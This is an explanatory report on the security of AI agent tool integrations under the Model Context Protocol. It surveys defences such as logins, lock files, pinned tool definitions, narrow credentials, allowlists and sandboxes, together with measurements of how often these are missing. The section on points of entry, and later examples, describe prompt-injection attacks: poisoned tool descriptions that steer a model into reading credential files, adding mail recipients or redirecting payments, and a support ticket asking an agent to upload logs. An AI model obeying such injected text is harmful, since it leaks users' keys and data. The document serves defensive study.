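# Why cheap security measures for AI agent tools are put off

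## How AI agents use third-party tools and where attackers get in

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions on a user's behalf. The model on its own can only produce text, so the agent needs a tool integration, a connection to outside software, to read a mailbox, query a database or change a file in a code repository. Much of that software comes from third parties, and users give it credentials, such as an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) for the company's mail.

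Some measures that would make these connections safer are simple to build. The operator of a tool can require a login. A user can install one exact version and refuse later ones until someone has reviewed them. The AI application can check whether a tool's description has changed since the user approved it. But developers and companies often leave these measures out. How much that matters depends on how an agent connects to its tools.

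### Hosts, clients and servers

At first, developers wrote a separate connector for every pairing of a model with a data source. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) calls this the M×N integration problem, because ten models and a hundred data sources could need a thousand connectors. Plugins, such as the ones OpenAI introduced for its own products, gave tools a standard description but tied developers to one vendor. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that works with any model, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, *From TCP/IP to MCP*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP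 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

The protocol has three parts. The host is the application in front of the user, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It keeps the conversation, talks to the model and enforces permissions. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. A client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. The maintainers write on the Model Context Protocol architecture page that servers should be "extremely easy to build", with the complicated work left to the host. They also write that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server.

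A server can run on the user's machine or somewhere on the network. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes the configuration file where users set this up. For a local server, the file holds a command that the host runs to start the server. For a remote server, it holds little more than a web address. A local server is therefore ordinary downloaded software, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide warns that it runs with the same privileges as the client that starts it. A remote server's code is not stored on the user's machine, but its operator can change it at any time without the user installing anything.

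Users find servers through registries, which are public catalogues like those for other software. Some registries store the files, as npm does for JavaScript packages. Others, such as mcp.so, mostly link to code hosted elsewhere. The protocol's official registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. Its operators leave code scanning to the package registries and other catalogues, according to the Model Context Protocol registry documentation. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, worry that users will mistake a listing for a sign of vetting.

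An agent skill is a downloadable set of written instructions for some kind of task. The listing for ClawHub's *MCP Best Practices*, for example, describes when the model should use the skill and gives a one-line command that installs it by name. Skills resemble MCP servers and the older plugins in two ways: text written by a stranger helps the model decide what to do, and people rely on a tool's name instead of judging who wrote it.

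### The path of a tool call

Errico and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks an assistant to book a flight from London to New York next week. The host is connected to a booking server, whose tools include FlightSearch, Reservation and PaymentProcessor.

Before the model can use any of the server's tools, the client sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with a definition of each tool, which includes a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, whose description is "Get current weather information for a location" and whose only input is the location, as text. A definition for FlightSearch would require two cities and a date.

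When the traveller types the request, the host sends the model a message containing the host's standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model compares the request with the tool descriptions, selects FlightSearch and fills in the cities and the date. Its output is only text, structured so that the host can process it. The client passes it to the server as a `tools/call` request, the server runs the search, and the host adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model can then write an answer or output another tool call.

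If the traveller picks a flight, the same loop runs again with Reservation and PaymentProcessor. This time the server acts with the traveller's credentials, using a token from the initial setup to charge the account. The payment company receives a valid token, but the token doesn't show whether the traveller wanted this purchase or whether some other text in the conversation led the model to make it.

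A person can stop the process just before the call. Li and Gao looked at four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and report that hosts prompt the user to confirm each call by default, but also offer an auto-run mode that skips the prompt. The protocol's maintainers write that a human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call, which in technical standards is a recommendation. They are firmer in the Model Context Protocol overview, writing that hosts "must" obtain consent before invoking any tool, but they concede on the same page that the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

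Li and Gao built test servers, connected them to the four hosts and ran each available pairing of host and model five times, comparing the logs of the model's output with what the host then did. They found that hosts carry out the model's choice without independently verifying it. A host would even try to invoke a tool that no longer existed on the server and appeared only in the conversation history. The trials show that such failures can happen, but Li and Gao make no claim about how often they would happen in ordinary use.

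### Four points of entry

The simplest way in requires no deception. A company might put a server in front of its customer database so that employees can query it from their AI assistants, but let the server answer anyone who has the address. A stranger who finds the address can send `tools/list` to see the available tools, then call one. The server queries the database with the company's credentials and returns the records, without any model taking part. The protocol allows this because authorization is optional under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page. The earliest version of the protocol had no authentication mechanism, and Errico and colleagues date its first support for OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access without sharing a password, to March 2025. A server without OAuth may still check credentials some other way, so *Exposed by Design* (2026), a series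 of internet scans from July 2026, separately counts servers that let callers use their tools without any credential.

An attacker can also supply the server. When Errico and colleagues were writing, Slack had no official MCP server, but PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, had two unofficial ones, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`. Either may have been harmless, but the install command doesn't show who wrote the package. A malicious package could have copied the private keys on the user's machine to an outside address the first time it ran. Attackers can also take over honest servers. Li and Gao found setup examples on mcp.so that exposed the owners' access tokens, which would let an attacker alter the real server. They also describe registry links that lead to abandoned GitHub account names, which an attacker can claim to receive anyone who follows the link.

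An attacker can poison a tool's definition without putting any malicious code in the tool. Suppose a tool adds two numbers correctly, but its description includes an instruction to open the file containing the user's login keys before every sum and copy the contents into a field called "note". Some hosts show the user only the server's name and a switch to turn it on, while the model receives the whole description. If the model complies, it opens the file with another tool and passes the keys to the adding tool as an extra input. Li and Gao confirmed that a malicious description can steer a model into operations such as reading credential files, with no malicious code on the server. A poisoned description can also affect how the model uses other servers, because the model receives the definitions from every connected server together. For example, an instruction in the adding tool's description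 could lead the model to add an extra recipient to each message it sends through a legitimate mail server. The rule that servers cannot look into one another does not prevent this.

The last of the four is a change after approval, often called a rug pull. For example, a user might approve a note-taking server whose tool "saves a note". Two months later, the operator edits the description so that the model attaches the user's ten most recent messages to every note. According to Li and Gao, hosts fetch the latest definitions whenever they restart, so the new description can reach the host without the user clicking anything.

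The protocol includes a notice that the list of tools has changed, but the notice doesn't describe the change, goes only to clients that have subscribed to it, and comes from the party that made the change. The July 2026 revision added an expiry time for stored tool lists (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This helps a client decide when to fetch the list again, but not whether the new list matches the one the user approved. The official registry keeps no history of definitions that would allow that check. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, identifies the missing history as a central weakness, having found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise. Honest developers also revise their tools, so a change alone does not prove that a server is malicious.

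### A description that works as an instruction

Malicious packages and unsecured servers are old problems, but tool definitions are a newer part of the software supply chain, the outside components a program relies on. The model reads a tool's description when choosing its next action, so the wording affects its behaviour, and the model may obey instructions written there. Only people read an ordinary package's description, so a false one doesn't change how the program runs.

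Security teams have few ready ways to inspect a third-party tool. They commonly use static analysis, which examines code for dangerous patterns without running it. Li and Gao point out that this analysis does not cover tool descriptions, because they are prose. Errico and colleagues describe a broader problem. Static review relies on the source code fixing what a program can do, but an agent chooses its sequence of actions as it works, based on the task and the data it encounters. The same wording, such as a request to "include recent messages for context", might be a useful feature in one tool and a means of stealing data in another.

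Labels written by a server's own author offer weak protection. Since March 2025, the protocol has had tool annotations, which let servers mark a tool as, say, read-only or destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Because an attacker can falsely mark a tool read-only, the maintainers tell clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. Whoever chose the server must therefore still decide whether to trust it.

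A remote server sends its tool definitions over the network while the agent is in use, so a user who has fixed the exact version of every package on their machine could still receive a new version of a tool's description the next day.

### What counts as a deferred measure

Deferral means leaving out a known and available measure for now, whether somebody decided to wait or nobody got round to it. The measures discussed here are technically modest, meaning that engineers can build them with existing methods. Examples include checking a login and comparing the current text with a saved copy.

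Bucknall and colleagues separate practical obstacles to adding security, such as slower performance or the need to keep older systems working, from economic ones, where the security is not hard to add but the incentives discourage it. Either kind can delay even a small measure, and sometimes waiting is reasonable. In the July 2026 revision, for example, clients must now check a field that names the login service behind a response, which makes it harder for a malicious service to impersonate an honest one and collect its access codes. The maintainers describe the check as low-cost, but they have postponed to a future version the rule that clients should reject responses without the field. In the meantime, they have asked login services to start supplying it. The maintainers gave a reason and a next step for this delay, but many other measures have been put off with neither.

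Attackers can also inject prompts through ordinary content that the agent has to read to do its job. Errico and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a customer who writes a support ticket asking the agent to collect all the logs it can reach and upload them to an outside address. This attack can work even if the server is genuine and requires a login, the package is the right version, and the tool definitions have not changed since the user approved them, because agents cannot reliably tell legitimate information from malicious instructions. No known method fixes this completely, so organisations cannot fairly be accused of putting off a full fix, though they can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may read and where it may send data.

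A poisoned tool definition works in the same way, by presenting text that the model may follow. It is easier to check than a support ticket because it is short, comes from a known server and should stay the same from day to day, so a host can compare it with an approved copy. No such copy exists for a support ticket, since each one is new. The comparison can reveal later changes to a definition, but it cannot show that the approved version was free of malicious instructions. Someone has to review that first version, and if the reviewer is another language model, it can be misled by the same text.

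## The security measures in question and how each works

An open server, a malicious package, a poisoned tool definition and a change after approval need different defences. For example, a login keeps strangers out of a server but doesn't protect users from a server whose author is the attacker. Each of the six measures described here leaves gaps that another can partly fill.

### Requiring a login

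The operator of a network server can require callers to identify themselves before the server lists or runs any tool. The protocol uses OAuth for this, which adds an authorization server to sign users in and issue access tokens. The authorization server can be part of the same system as the MCP server or a separate login service that the company already has.

The Model Context Protocol authorization page describes how a client gets and uses an access token. The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the standard web error 401 and points to a short document that names the authorization server. The client then opens the user's browser, where the user signs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends the client a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also present a secret that it generated at the start,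 so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. From then on, the client attaches the token to every request, and the server must check that the token is still valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server.

Without that last check, a token for the company's calendar might also open its customer database. The Model Context Protocol security guide also forbids servers from accepting a token meant for another service and passing it along. If a server did this, the other service's logs could show the wrong caller, and someone with a stolen token could use the server as a relay.

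The procedure applies only to servers reached over the web. A local server usually communicates with the host that started it through a channel other programs cannot use, and reads its credentials from settings on the machine.

If the customer-database server requires a login, a stranger who finds its address gets an error instead of a list of tools. A caller with a valid account still gets in, so the server has to check separately which records each user may see. A login also doesn't protect users from a malicious server operator, who can require one too. As a rough estimate, connecting one server to a company's existing login service might take one to three days.

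### Installing from a lock file

The start command for a local server may automatically fetch the newest release of its package. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists always using the "latest" version as a form of missing integrity checks. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan*, which announces a security scanner for MCP servers, also gives readers a command that contains `@latest`.

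A lock file replaces "latest" with a fixed list of versions. In JavaScript, the user creates a small project that names the server and the version they want. The package manager, npm, works out every dependency and writes the exact version and hash of each into a file called `package-lock.json`. After someone has reviewed the list, the command `npm ci` installs only what is on it and stops if a downloaded file doesn't match its hash. Python's installer, pip, has a similar option called `--require-hashes`. The user then edits the host's configuration to start the installed copy instead of downloading the server by name.

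That final edit is easy to skip because a start command such as `npx some-server@1.4.2` looks pinned, but it fixes only the version of the server itself. The server's dependencies, of which there may be dozens, can still change from one installation to the next. Hashes also let the installer check that the registry has delivered the same file under a given version number, which the user would otherwise have to trust.

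If an attacker takes over a publisher's account and releases a malicious version, users with a lock file don't receive it until they accept the update. A lock file also prevents the rollback that *MCP-38* describes, in which an attacker pushes clients back to an old version with a known vulnerability.

The lock file doesn't protect against a package that was already malicious when it was first installed, because it ensures that every machine gets that same package. Some servers also load part of their code from elsewhere after they start, and the lock file doesn't list that code. *MCP-38* gives the example of a server that fetches its main functions from an outside content network, where an attacker replaces the files after the server has passed review. The lock file doesn't cover remote servers either.

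Setting this up for one server might take under an hour (an estimate), most of it spent looking through the dependencies. After that, someone has to decide which updates to accept.

### Pinning tool definitions

A lock file fixes the files on disk, but the model acts on text that the server sends while it is running. Pinning the tool definitions applies the same idea to that text. A host, or a program placed between the host and the server, can do it in six steps:

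1. Fetch the tool list and take the name, description and input format of each tool.
2. Write the three fields in a standard form, with the same order, spacing and character encoding every time.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the result.
4. Show the definition to the user or a reviewer. On approval, store the hash and the full text under the server's identity and the tool's name.
5. Each time the client fetches the list again, repeat the first three steps and compare the new hash with the stored one.
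6. If they match, pass the definition to the model. If they differ, or if no stored hash exists, withhold the tool, show the difference and wait for a decision.

The stored value is *h* = SHA-256(*C*(*n*, *d*, *s*)), where *n* is the tool's name, *d* is its description, *s* is its input format (called a schema), and *C* is the rule that puts them in standard form. The model receives a tool only if the newly computed *h* equals the approved one.

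Take `get_weather`, the protocol's own example tool, with a second line added to its description. With the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces, its standard form is:

```json
{"description":"Get current weather information for a location.\nTemperatures are in Celsius.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"location":{"type":"string"}},"required":["location"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_weather"}
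```

Without a standard form, a server that sent the same fields in a different order would trigger a false alarm, because the text would change even though its meaning had not. SHA-256 turns text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash, so an attacker can't adjust a poisoned description until its hash matches that of the approved one.

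Now the developer tidies up the wording:

```diff
- Get current weather information for a location.
- Temperatures are in Celsius.
+ Get the current weather for a town or city.
+ Temperatures are in degrees Celsius.
```

The new hash is completely different from the old one, as it would be if the developer had moved a comma or added a paragraph telling the model to open the user's password file, so the hash doesn't show how serious the edit is. The host withholds `get_weather` and displays the old and new lines. It needs the full text to do this because it can't reconstruct the old description from a hash. A reviewer can see within seconds that the edit is harmless, and on approval the host replaces the stored hash and text.

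Earlier versions of the protocol opened each connection with a handshake, which was a natural time to run the check. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) page says the July revision removed both the handshake and sessions, so the host should now run the check every time it fetches the tool list. Between fetches, the host can reuse a stored list until it expires, so the model receives text the host has already checked. The revision also recommends that servers return their tools in a consistent order, but a host that hashes each tool separately doesn't depend on this.

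*We built the security layer MCP always needed* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes the security company's working version, mcp-context-protector. The program runs between the host and the server, and works with any host and any server without changes to either. Until the user approves a new server, the program blocks all of its tools and doesn't forward their descriptions. If a tool changes later, the program blocks only that tool. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server, because the model reads those instructions too. During review, the program makes terminal control characters visible, because an attacker can use them to hide part of a description from the user.

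A pin covers only the fields that go into the hash. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports that MCP-Scan also had a pinning feature, but that it hashed only the description. A change to the inputs alone would have passed the check. The paper also describes a real change of input in Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's machine. Version 0.1.35 added an input called `shell` that lets the agent choose the program that interprets a command. A user who had written a rule about permitted commands with one interpreter in mind could no longer be sure what the rule allowed.

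Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval again only when a new input format permits something that the old one did not. Across 604 releases of 39 servers, their rule would have triggered 645 approval requests for existing tools, compared with 2,004 for a pin on the whole definition. But the rule ignores edits to descriptions, so the weather edit and a poisoned description would both pass without a new request. A defence against tool poisoning has to keep the description in the hash. Their program added 0.47 milliseconds to each call, so speed is a weak argument against checking.

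Developers could also sign their definitions. *ETDI* (2025) proposes this together with OAuth. In Gaire and colleagues' summary, the provider signs each definition with a private key and gives it a version label that cannot be reused. Any functional change requires a new signature and a new approval. A signature helps at the first installation, when the user has no earlier hash to compare, because it ties the definition to the holder of a known key. However, Trail of Bits points out that server developers would need key management systems, which the protocol does not require today.

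Signatures take little computing time. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, measured a related system that signs each tool request rather than the tool's definition. It puts the request in a standard form, checks it against a policy, signs it, and verifies the signature before the tool runs. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on edge devices, which are small computers outside a data centre. The system rejected more than 98.7 per cent of requests that were expired, malformed, replayed or against the policy. These figures concern tampering with requests, and the tests assumed that the signing keys were safe.

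A user might need half an hour to put an existing wrapper around a server and read its definitions, while a developer might need one or two weeks to build pinning and a readable review screen into a host. Both figures are estimates.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

The first three measures are meant to keep an attacker out. Limiting credentials reduces what an attacker can do after getting in, or what a genuine agent can do after following a malicious instruction.

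OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read` and `files:write`. Under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, a server should list the scopes an operation needs when it first refuses a request. The client can then request `files:read` alone, so a user who only wants summaries never has to grant write permission. If the agent later tries to change a file, the server returns a 403 error that lists `files:write`. The client then gets the user's approval and obtains a new token that covers both scopes.

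Tokens can also expire after a short time, which limits their value to anyone who copies one from a log. The authorization server may issue a refresh token, which the client uses to obtain new access tokens so that users don't have to sign in every hour. A refresh token is therefore more valuable to a thief than an access token. Attackers can steal tokens from client storage and server logs, according to the Model Context Protocol pages.

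Scopes help only if someone divides them sensibly. Under the protocol, when a server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the client should request every scope the server lists as supported. If the developer has listed every possible scope, the client will request them all. The Model Context Protocol security guide includes such exhaustive lists among common mistakes, along with using catch-all scopes such as `full-access` and bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts.

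A narrow token still permits harm within its scope. An agent that sends mail needs a token for sending mail, and a poisoned description could lead it to send the wrong message to the wrong person. Access is harder to narrow in practice for local servers, which often use an API key (a fixed password for software). The user has to restrict the key in the settings of the service that issued it, and some services offer only one key, with full access.

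Narrowing an existing key's permissions might take about an hour per service, if the service allows it. A server developer who has to divide the tools into scopes and check those scopes on every call might need several days.

### Allowing only approved servers

An organisation can also decide in advance which servers its employees may connect to. It lists the servers already in use, reviews each one and names a person responsible for it. An administrator then sets the hosts to refuse any server that has not been approved. Errico and colleagues suggest enforcing this through a private registry, from which employees install approved servers, or a gateway that all tool traffic passes through.

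Each entry needs to identify a server precisely, by its full package name and hash if it is local or its exact web address if it is remote. "Slack" alone would not be enough, because PyPI has two unofficial Slack packages. Microsoft recommends restricting individual tools too, by turning off the "Allow all" setting and enabling only the ones an agent needs. For example, an agent that answers questions about invoices doesn't need a tool that deletes them.

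An allowlist prevents an employee from installing a lookalike package or an unexamined server, but it doesn't detect later changes to an approved server's tools. In an example from Microsoft, a finance team connects an agent to its vendor records, its mail and an outside server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the server without a separate security review. Later, a developer changes the tool's description so that the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary with its next request. The server is on the allowlist throughout, and the agent has permission for every step it takes. The organisation would need a pin on the description to notice the change, and Microsoft advises reviewing such edits as strictly as edits to the agent's own standing instructions.

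For a company with a few dozen servers, the first inventory and review could take an estimated one to two weeks, depending largely on whether the reviewers read code or only confirm who the publisher is.

### Running servers in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment where a program can reach only the files, network addresses and other resources it has permission to use. The Model Context Protocol security guide recommends starting local servers with minimal privileges and letting users add more, such as access to one folder. It is hard to work out which privileges a server needs, because the tool breaks if it has too few and the sandbox protects little if it has too many.

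Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, built a two-part system that limits what a server can access. The first part is a manifest, a short file modelled on the permissions of Android apps. It lists the kinds of access the server requires, such as reading files, reading environment variables (settings that often hold passwords) or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user turns these general permissions into specific ones, for example read-only access to a single project folder. The second part, AgentBox, runs the server in a container, an isolated environment created with the widely used program Docker. The container includes only the approved folders and settings, and its firewall blocks every address the user has not approved. The server needs no changes.

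Developers have little reason to write manifests for a system that few people use, so Bühler and colleagues had language models generate them from each server's code and documentation. One model wrote five drafts per server, and a stronger model merged them. The model fees for 296 popular servers totalled $99.25, including a second run using Android's own list of permissions. According to the generated manifests, 83 per cent of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74 per cent needed to read files. Most servers therefore cannot work in a fully closed sandbox, and the protection depends on how narrowly the user limits the allowed folders and addresses.

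To test the manifests, Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. About three quarters did not reply. The reported percentages imply that 17 developers accepted their manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The headline accuracy of 80.9 per cent is therefore based on 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions, and the developers who replied may not be typical.

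A second test gives a firmer figure. Two of the paper's authors wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated ones matched on 787 of 816 individual permissions, or 96.4 per cent. Many of these matches were on permissions that a server obviously didn't need, such as the camera, so the task was easier than the percentage suggests. Still, 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a permission that the human had included. Such an omission is more likely to break a feature than to let an attacker in.

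The attack tests were small. A server written to steal the user's private login key succeeded without the sandbox. With only the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and in the full sandbox it could not read the key. Bühler and colleagues then ran four servers with known kinds of malicious or vulnerable behaviour. AgentBox stopped the two that switched to an unapproved web address. It missed a flaw that let an attacker misuse a database connection the server needed. It also missed a clock server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server, because the clock server never tried to access a forbidden file or address. Of ten further servers from a public set of security exercises, AgentBox stopped the attacks on six, including one that relied on a change made after approval. It missed the attacks on three and blocked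 some of the attack routes on the tenth.

The sandbox added little delay. Starting a server took up to about 430 milliseconds longer, and ordinary operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. However, AgentBox downloads and installs the package before it applies the network limits, so a malicious installation script would run without those limits, though still inside the container. Installing from a reviewed lock file would reduce that risk.

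The two authors, both experienced in software, needed eight hours each to write 24 manifests, or about 20 minutes per server. The time does not include installing Docker or finding out why a tool has stopped working. A sandbox on the user's machine has no effect on a remote server.

### Unchanged software and trustworthy behaviour

A matching hash shows that an item is identical to the one somebody approved, and a valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed it, but neither is evidence that the software behaves well.

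If the weather tool runs on a remote server, its operator can change the code so that it records each location and sells the list, without changing the tool's definition. The definition's hash still matches, the login still works and the server is still on the allowlist. On a local server, the same change would arrive in a new release, and a lock file would hold it back until someone accepted the update. But the release could still carry a valid signature, because the real publisher made it. Ameur and colleagues tested such a case, in which a server changed its behaviour but kept the same input format. It got past every rule they compared, including a pin on the definition.

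Nik Kale, an engineer writing in VentureBeat, calls the two properties artifact integrity and behavioural integrity. He compares relying on signatures alone to the early years of secure websites, when a certificate gave strong assurance of a site's identity but didn't show whether the site deserved trust. He proposes that each tool come with a signed declaration of the addresses it contacts and the data it reads and writes. A program between the agent and the server would check every call against this declaration. This could work for a local server, because the user's machine can observe its connections, but a remote server makes its connections from the operator's machines, where the user cannot see them.

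Even on a local machine, a sandbox that checks only where data is sent can miss leaks. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested signed tools that did their advertised job while leaking data. They ran the tools under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a sandbox from Meta that limits the files and network addresses a tool can reach. It blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial, but it did not stop a tool that hid the data in requests to a permitted address. Aun and colleagues then generated 91 malicious variants. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own address and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. They see this as a limit of the method rather than a fault in Meta's program, which was not designed to inspect the contents of permitted requests.

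Their own system restricts the data a tool receives instead of judging the tool's behaviour. Each call runs in fresh copies of the tool, and each copy gets only the information that its destination is allowed to see. Malicious code can still run, but it has no access to data that the destination isn't allowed to see. Aun and colleagues detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, whereas between 5.9 and 74.5 per cent of runs leaked data under the other defences they tried. A call that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The larger burden falls on the organisation, which has to label its data and decide which destinations may see what. That is much more work than saving a hash, and few would call it a technically modest measure.

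For each of the six modest measures, the table below gives the approximate work and the relevant points of entry from the previous section. Entries marked "est." are estimates for a developer who already knows the system. The figure of 20 minutes per sandbox manifest comes from the hours Bühler and colleagues recorded.

| Measure | Set-up work | Recurring work | Entry point covered |
|---|---|---|---|
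| Login for network servers | 1–3 days per server with an existing login service (est.) | Remove old accounts; maintain the login settings | Open server |
| Lock file with hashes | Under 1 hour per server (est.) | Review and accept updates | Malicious package, if it arrives as a later release; local servers only |
| Pinned tool definitions | Half an hour per server with an existing wrapper; 1–2 weeks to build into a host (est.) | Review each changed definition | Change after approval, if the definition changes; poisoned definition, if the first review catches it |
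| Narrow, short-lived credentials | 1 hour per service for a user; several days for a server developer (est.) | Approve new permissions; replace fixed keys | None closed; limits the damage from all four |
| Allowlist of approved servers | 1–2 weeks for a few dozen servers (est.) | Review requests for new servers; recheck old entries | Malicious server, if it is unapproved |
| Sandbox | About 20 minutes per manifest, plus 1 day to set up containers (est.) | Adjust permissions when a server's needs change | Malicious local server; limits some damage from poisoned or changed definitions |

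## How often the measures are missing

Published estimates of the share of MCP servers that lack a login range from about 7 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Some researchers read source code and others tested servers on the internet, and their definitions of a missing login varied. Fewer studies cover pinning and credentials. Outsiders can't see an organisation's allowlist and sandbox settings, so the evidence on these comes mainly from what company staff report.

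### Servers that answer anyone

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to collect 28,715 addresses that showed signs of an MCP server. They sent each address the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Of these, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) offered their tools with no authentication, 2,312 (29 per cent) relied on a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45 per cent) used OAuth.

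Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. They don't give the sample's size, so readers can't use the 40.55 per cent figure to work out what share of servers expose something valuable. One server in the sample, which a company had meant for internal use, let any caller search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

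The 40.55 per cent may also count some services more than once. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates by network address, but when they later checked 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand, they found that 387 were redundant, for example because one service was running in several copies. They report no such check for the open servers.

*Exposed by Design* reports a much higher figure, 91.8 per cent, but this is the share of 414 tested servers that lacked OAuth. It includes some servers that asked for a fixed token or key instead, although the tokens were often empty or easy to guess. By the same definition, the figure from Zhou and colleagues would be about 70 per cent. The choice of servers probably explains much of the remaining gap, because the tests left out any server that answered the opening message with an authentication error, as a well-protected server should when a caller has no credentials.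 In the one scan that recorded whether callers could use a server's tools without any credential, 106 of 464 servers (23 per cent) allowed it.

The lowest estimate comes from a scan of source code. *Same Name, Different Server*, the September 2026 census, collected all 21,643 servers listed in the official registry in August and obtained code for 14,353 of them. Most of the others had no usable link to a code repository. A scanner searched the code for 31 patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness and flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.57 per cent of those scanned, for unauthenticated exposure. This category covers code that turns authentication off, accepts connections from outside the user's machine, or accepts requests from any website. The last two make a server easier to reach but don't prove that it lacks a login.

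### Correcting for false alarms

A scanner that searches for patterns will flag some harmless code, so the census's author checked a sample by hand. The sample had 414 items: 294 findings, 42 for each of the seven kinds of weakness that the scanner had detected, and 120 files in which it had flagged nothing. Of the 42 exposure findings, 30 were real. If the same proportion holds for all the servers flagged for exposure, the corrected figure is:

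(1,373 ÷ 14,353) × (30 ÷ 42) = 0.0957 × 0.714 = 0.0683, or 6.83 per cent

The sample of 42 is small, and the census gives a range of 5.4 to 7.9 per cent. Correcting for false positives lowers the estimate far more for some weaknesses than for others. The scanner flagged 1.06 per cent of servers for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands through a tool, but only 7 of the 42 sampled findings were real, so the corrected estimate is 0.18 per cent. For unpinned dependencies, 39 of 42 were real, so the estimate falls only from 2.96 to 2.75 per cent. The share of servers with at least one serious weakness falls from 11.14 to roughly 7.6 per cent.

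The calculation corrects for false alarms but not for problems the scanner missed. Two of the 120 unflagged files checked contained such a problem. The scanner read almost 249,000 files, and at the same rate about 4,000 of them would contain a missed problem, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. Both missed cases involved a server passing a caller's credential on to another service, so they are little evidence of how often the scanner missed problems with exposure or pinning. One person made all the judgements and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which also lowers the corrected figures.

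### Logins with flaws

Zhou and colleagues also tested OAuth logins, concentrating on servers with automatic client registration, which lets a new AI application register with the login service without manual setup. They found 1,118 such servers and tested the 119 that remained after they removed duplicates, servers they could not connect to or test, and 316 behind strict company access controls. All 119 had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6 per cent) had one in the registration step.

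When an application registers, it supplies the address where the login service should send the one-time code after the user signs in. On 114 of the 119 servers, anybody could register any address. An attacker can therefore register their own address and send the victim a login link. The victim signs in to the genuine service and approves the request, and the code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for an access token. The secret that an application generates at the start of a login doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker started the login and holds the secret. On 81 servers, an application could also leave out the secret or use a weaker form of it, which would let an attacker use a code stolen from a legitimate application.

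These 119 servers are about 5 per cent of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found, and they are not a random sample. The company access controls that ruled out 316 servers are themselves a protection, and servers whose operators approve each application by hand can't have the most common flaw. The result shows that many developers have added a login without restricting who can register with it, but not that every OAuth login for MCP is broken.

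### Versions left open

The census's figure of 2.75 per cent for unpinned dependencies covers servers whose own dependency list includes a package with no version constraint. The scanner did not check for lock files. A server can therefore pass this test and still install different code from one day to the next.

Users leave versions open much more often. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined public GitHub repositories that contain settings for AI coding agents. Of 1,063 setups with MCP configuration, 260 (24.5 per cent) named a server package without a version, typically in a start command such as `npx -y <package>`. That is 9.8 per cent of all 2,660 setups in the study, but many of those have no MCP configuration and so no server to pin.

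A setup that leaves the version open doesn't always get new code when the agent starts, because npm can reuse a copy already on the machine. The other three quarters of setups aren't necessarily safe from unexpected changes, because some may fix only the server's own version and others may connect only to remote servers.

### Changes that hosts accept

A missing check on tool definitions matters more if servers change often. The census compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. It found that 40.6 per cent had changed silently at least once, meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Of these, 3,242 had edited their description, and 370, or 4.2 per cent of the 8,900, had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. The census does not describe these moves as malicious,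 and most were probably routine migrations. But the registry entry looks the same whether the owner has changed hosting company or an attacker has taken over the server.

Among servers that changed after publication, the median time to the first change was less than a day, perhaps because developers correct mistakes as soon as they see the listing. A user who approved one of these servers on its first day may have reviewed a version that was replaced later that day.

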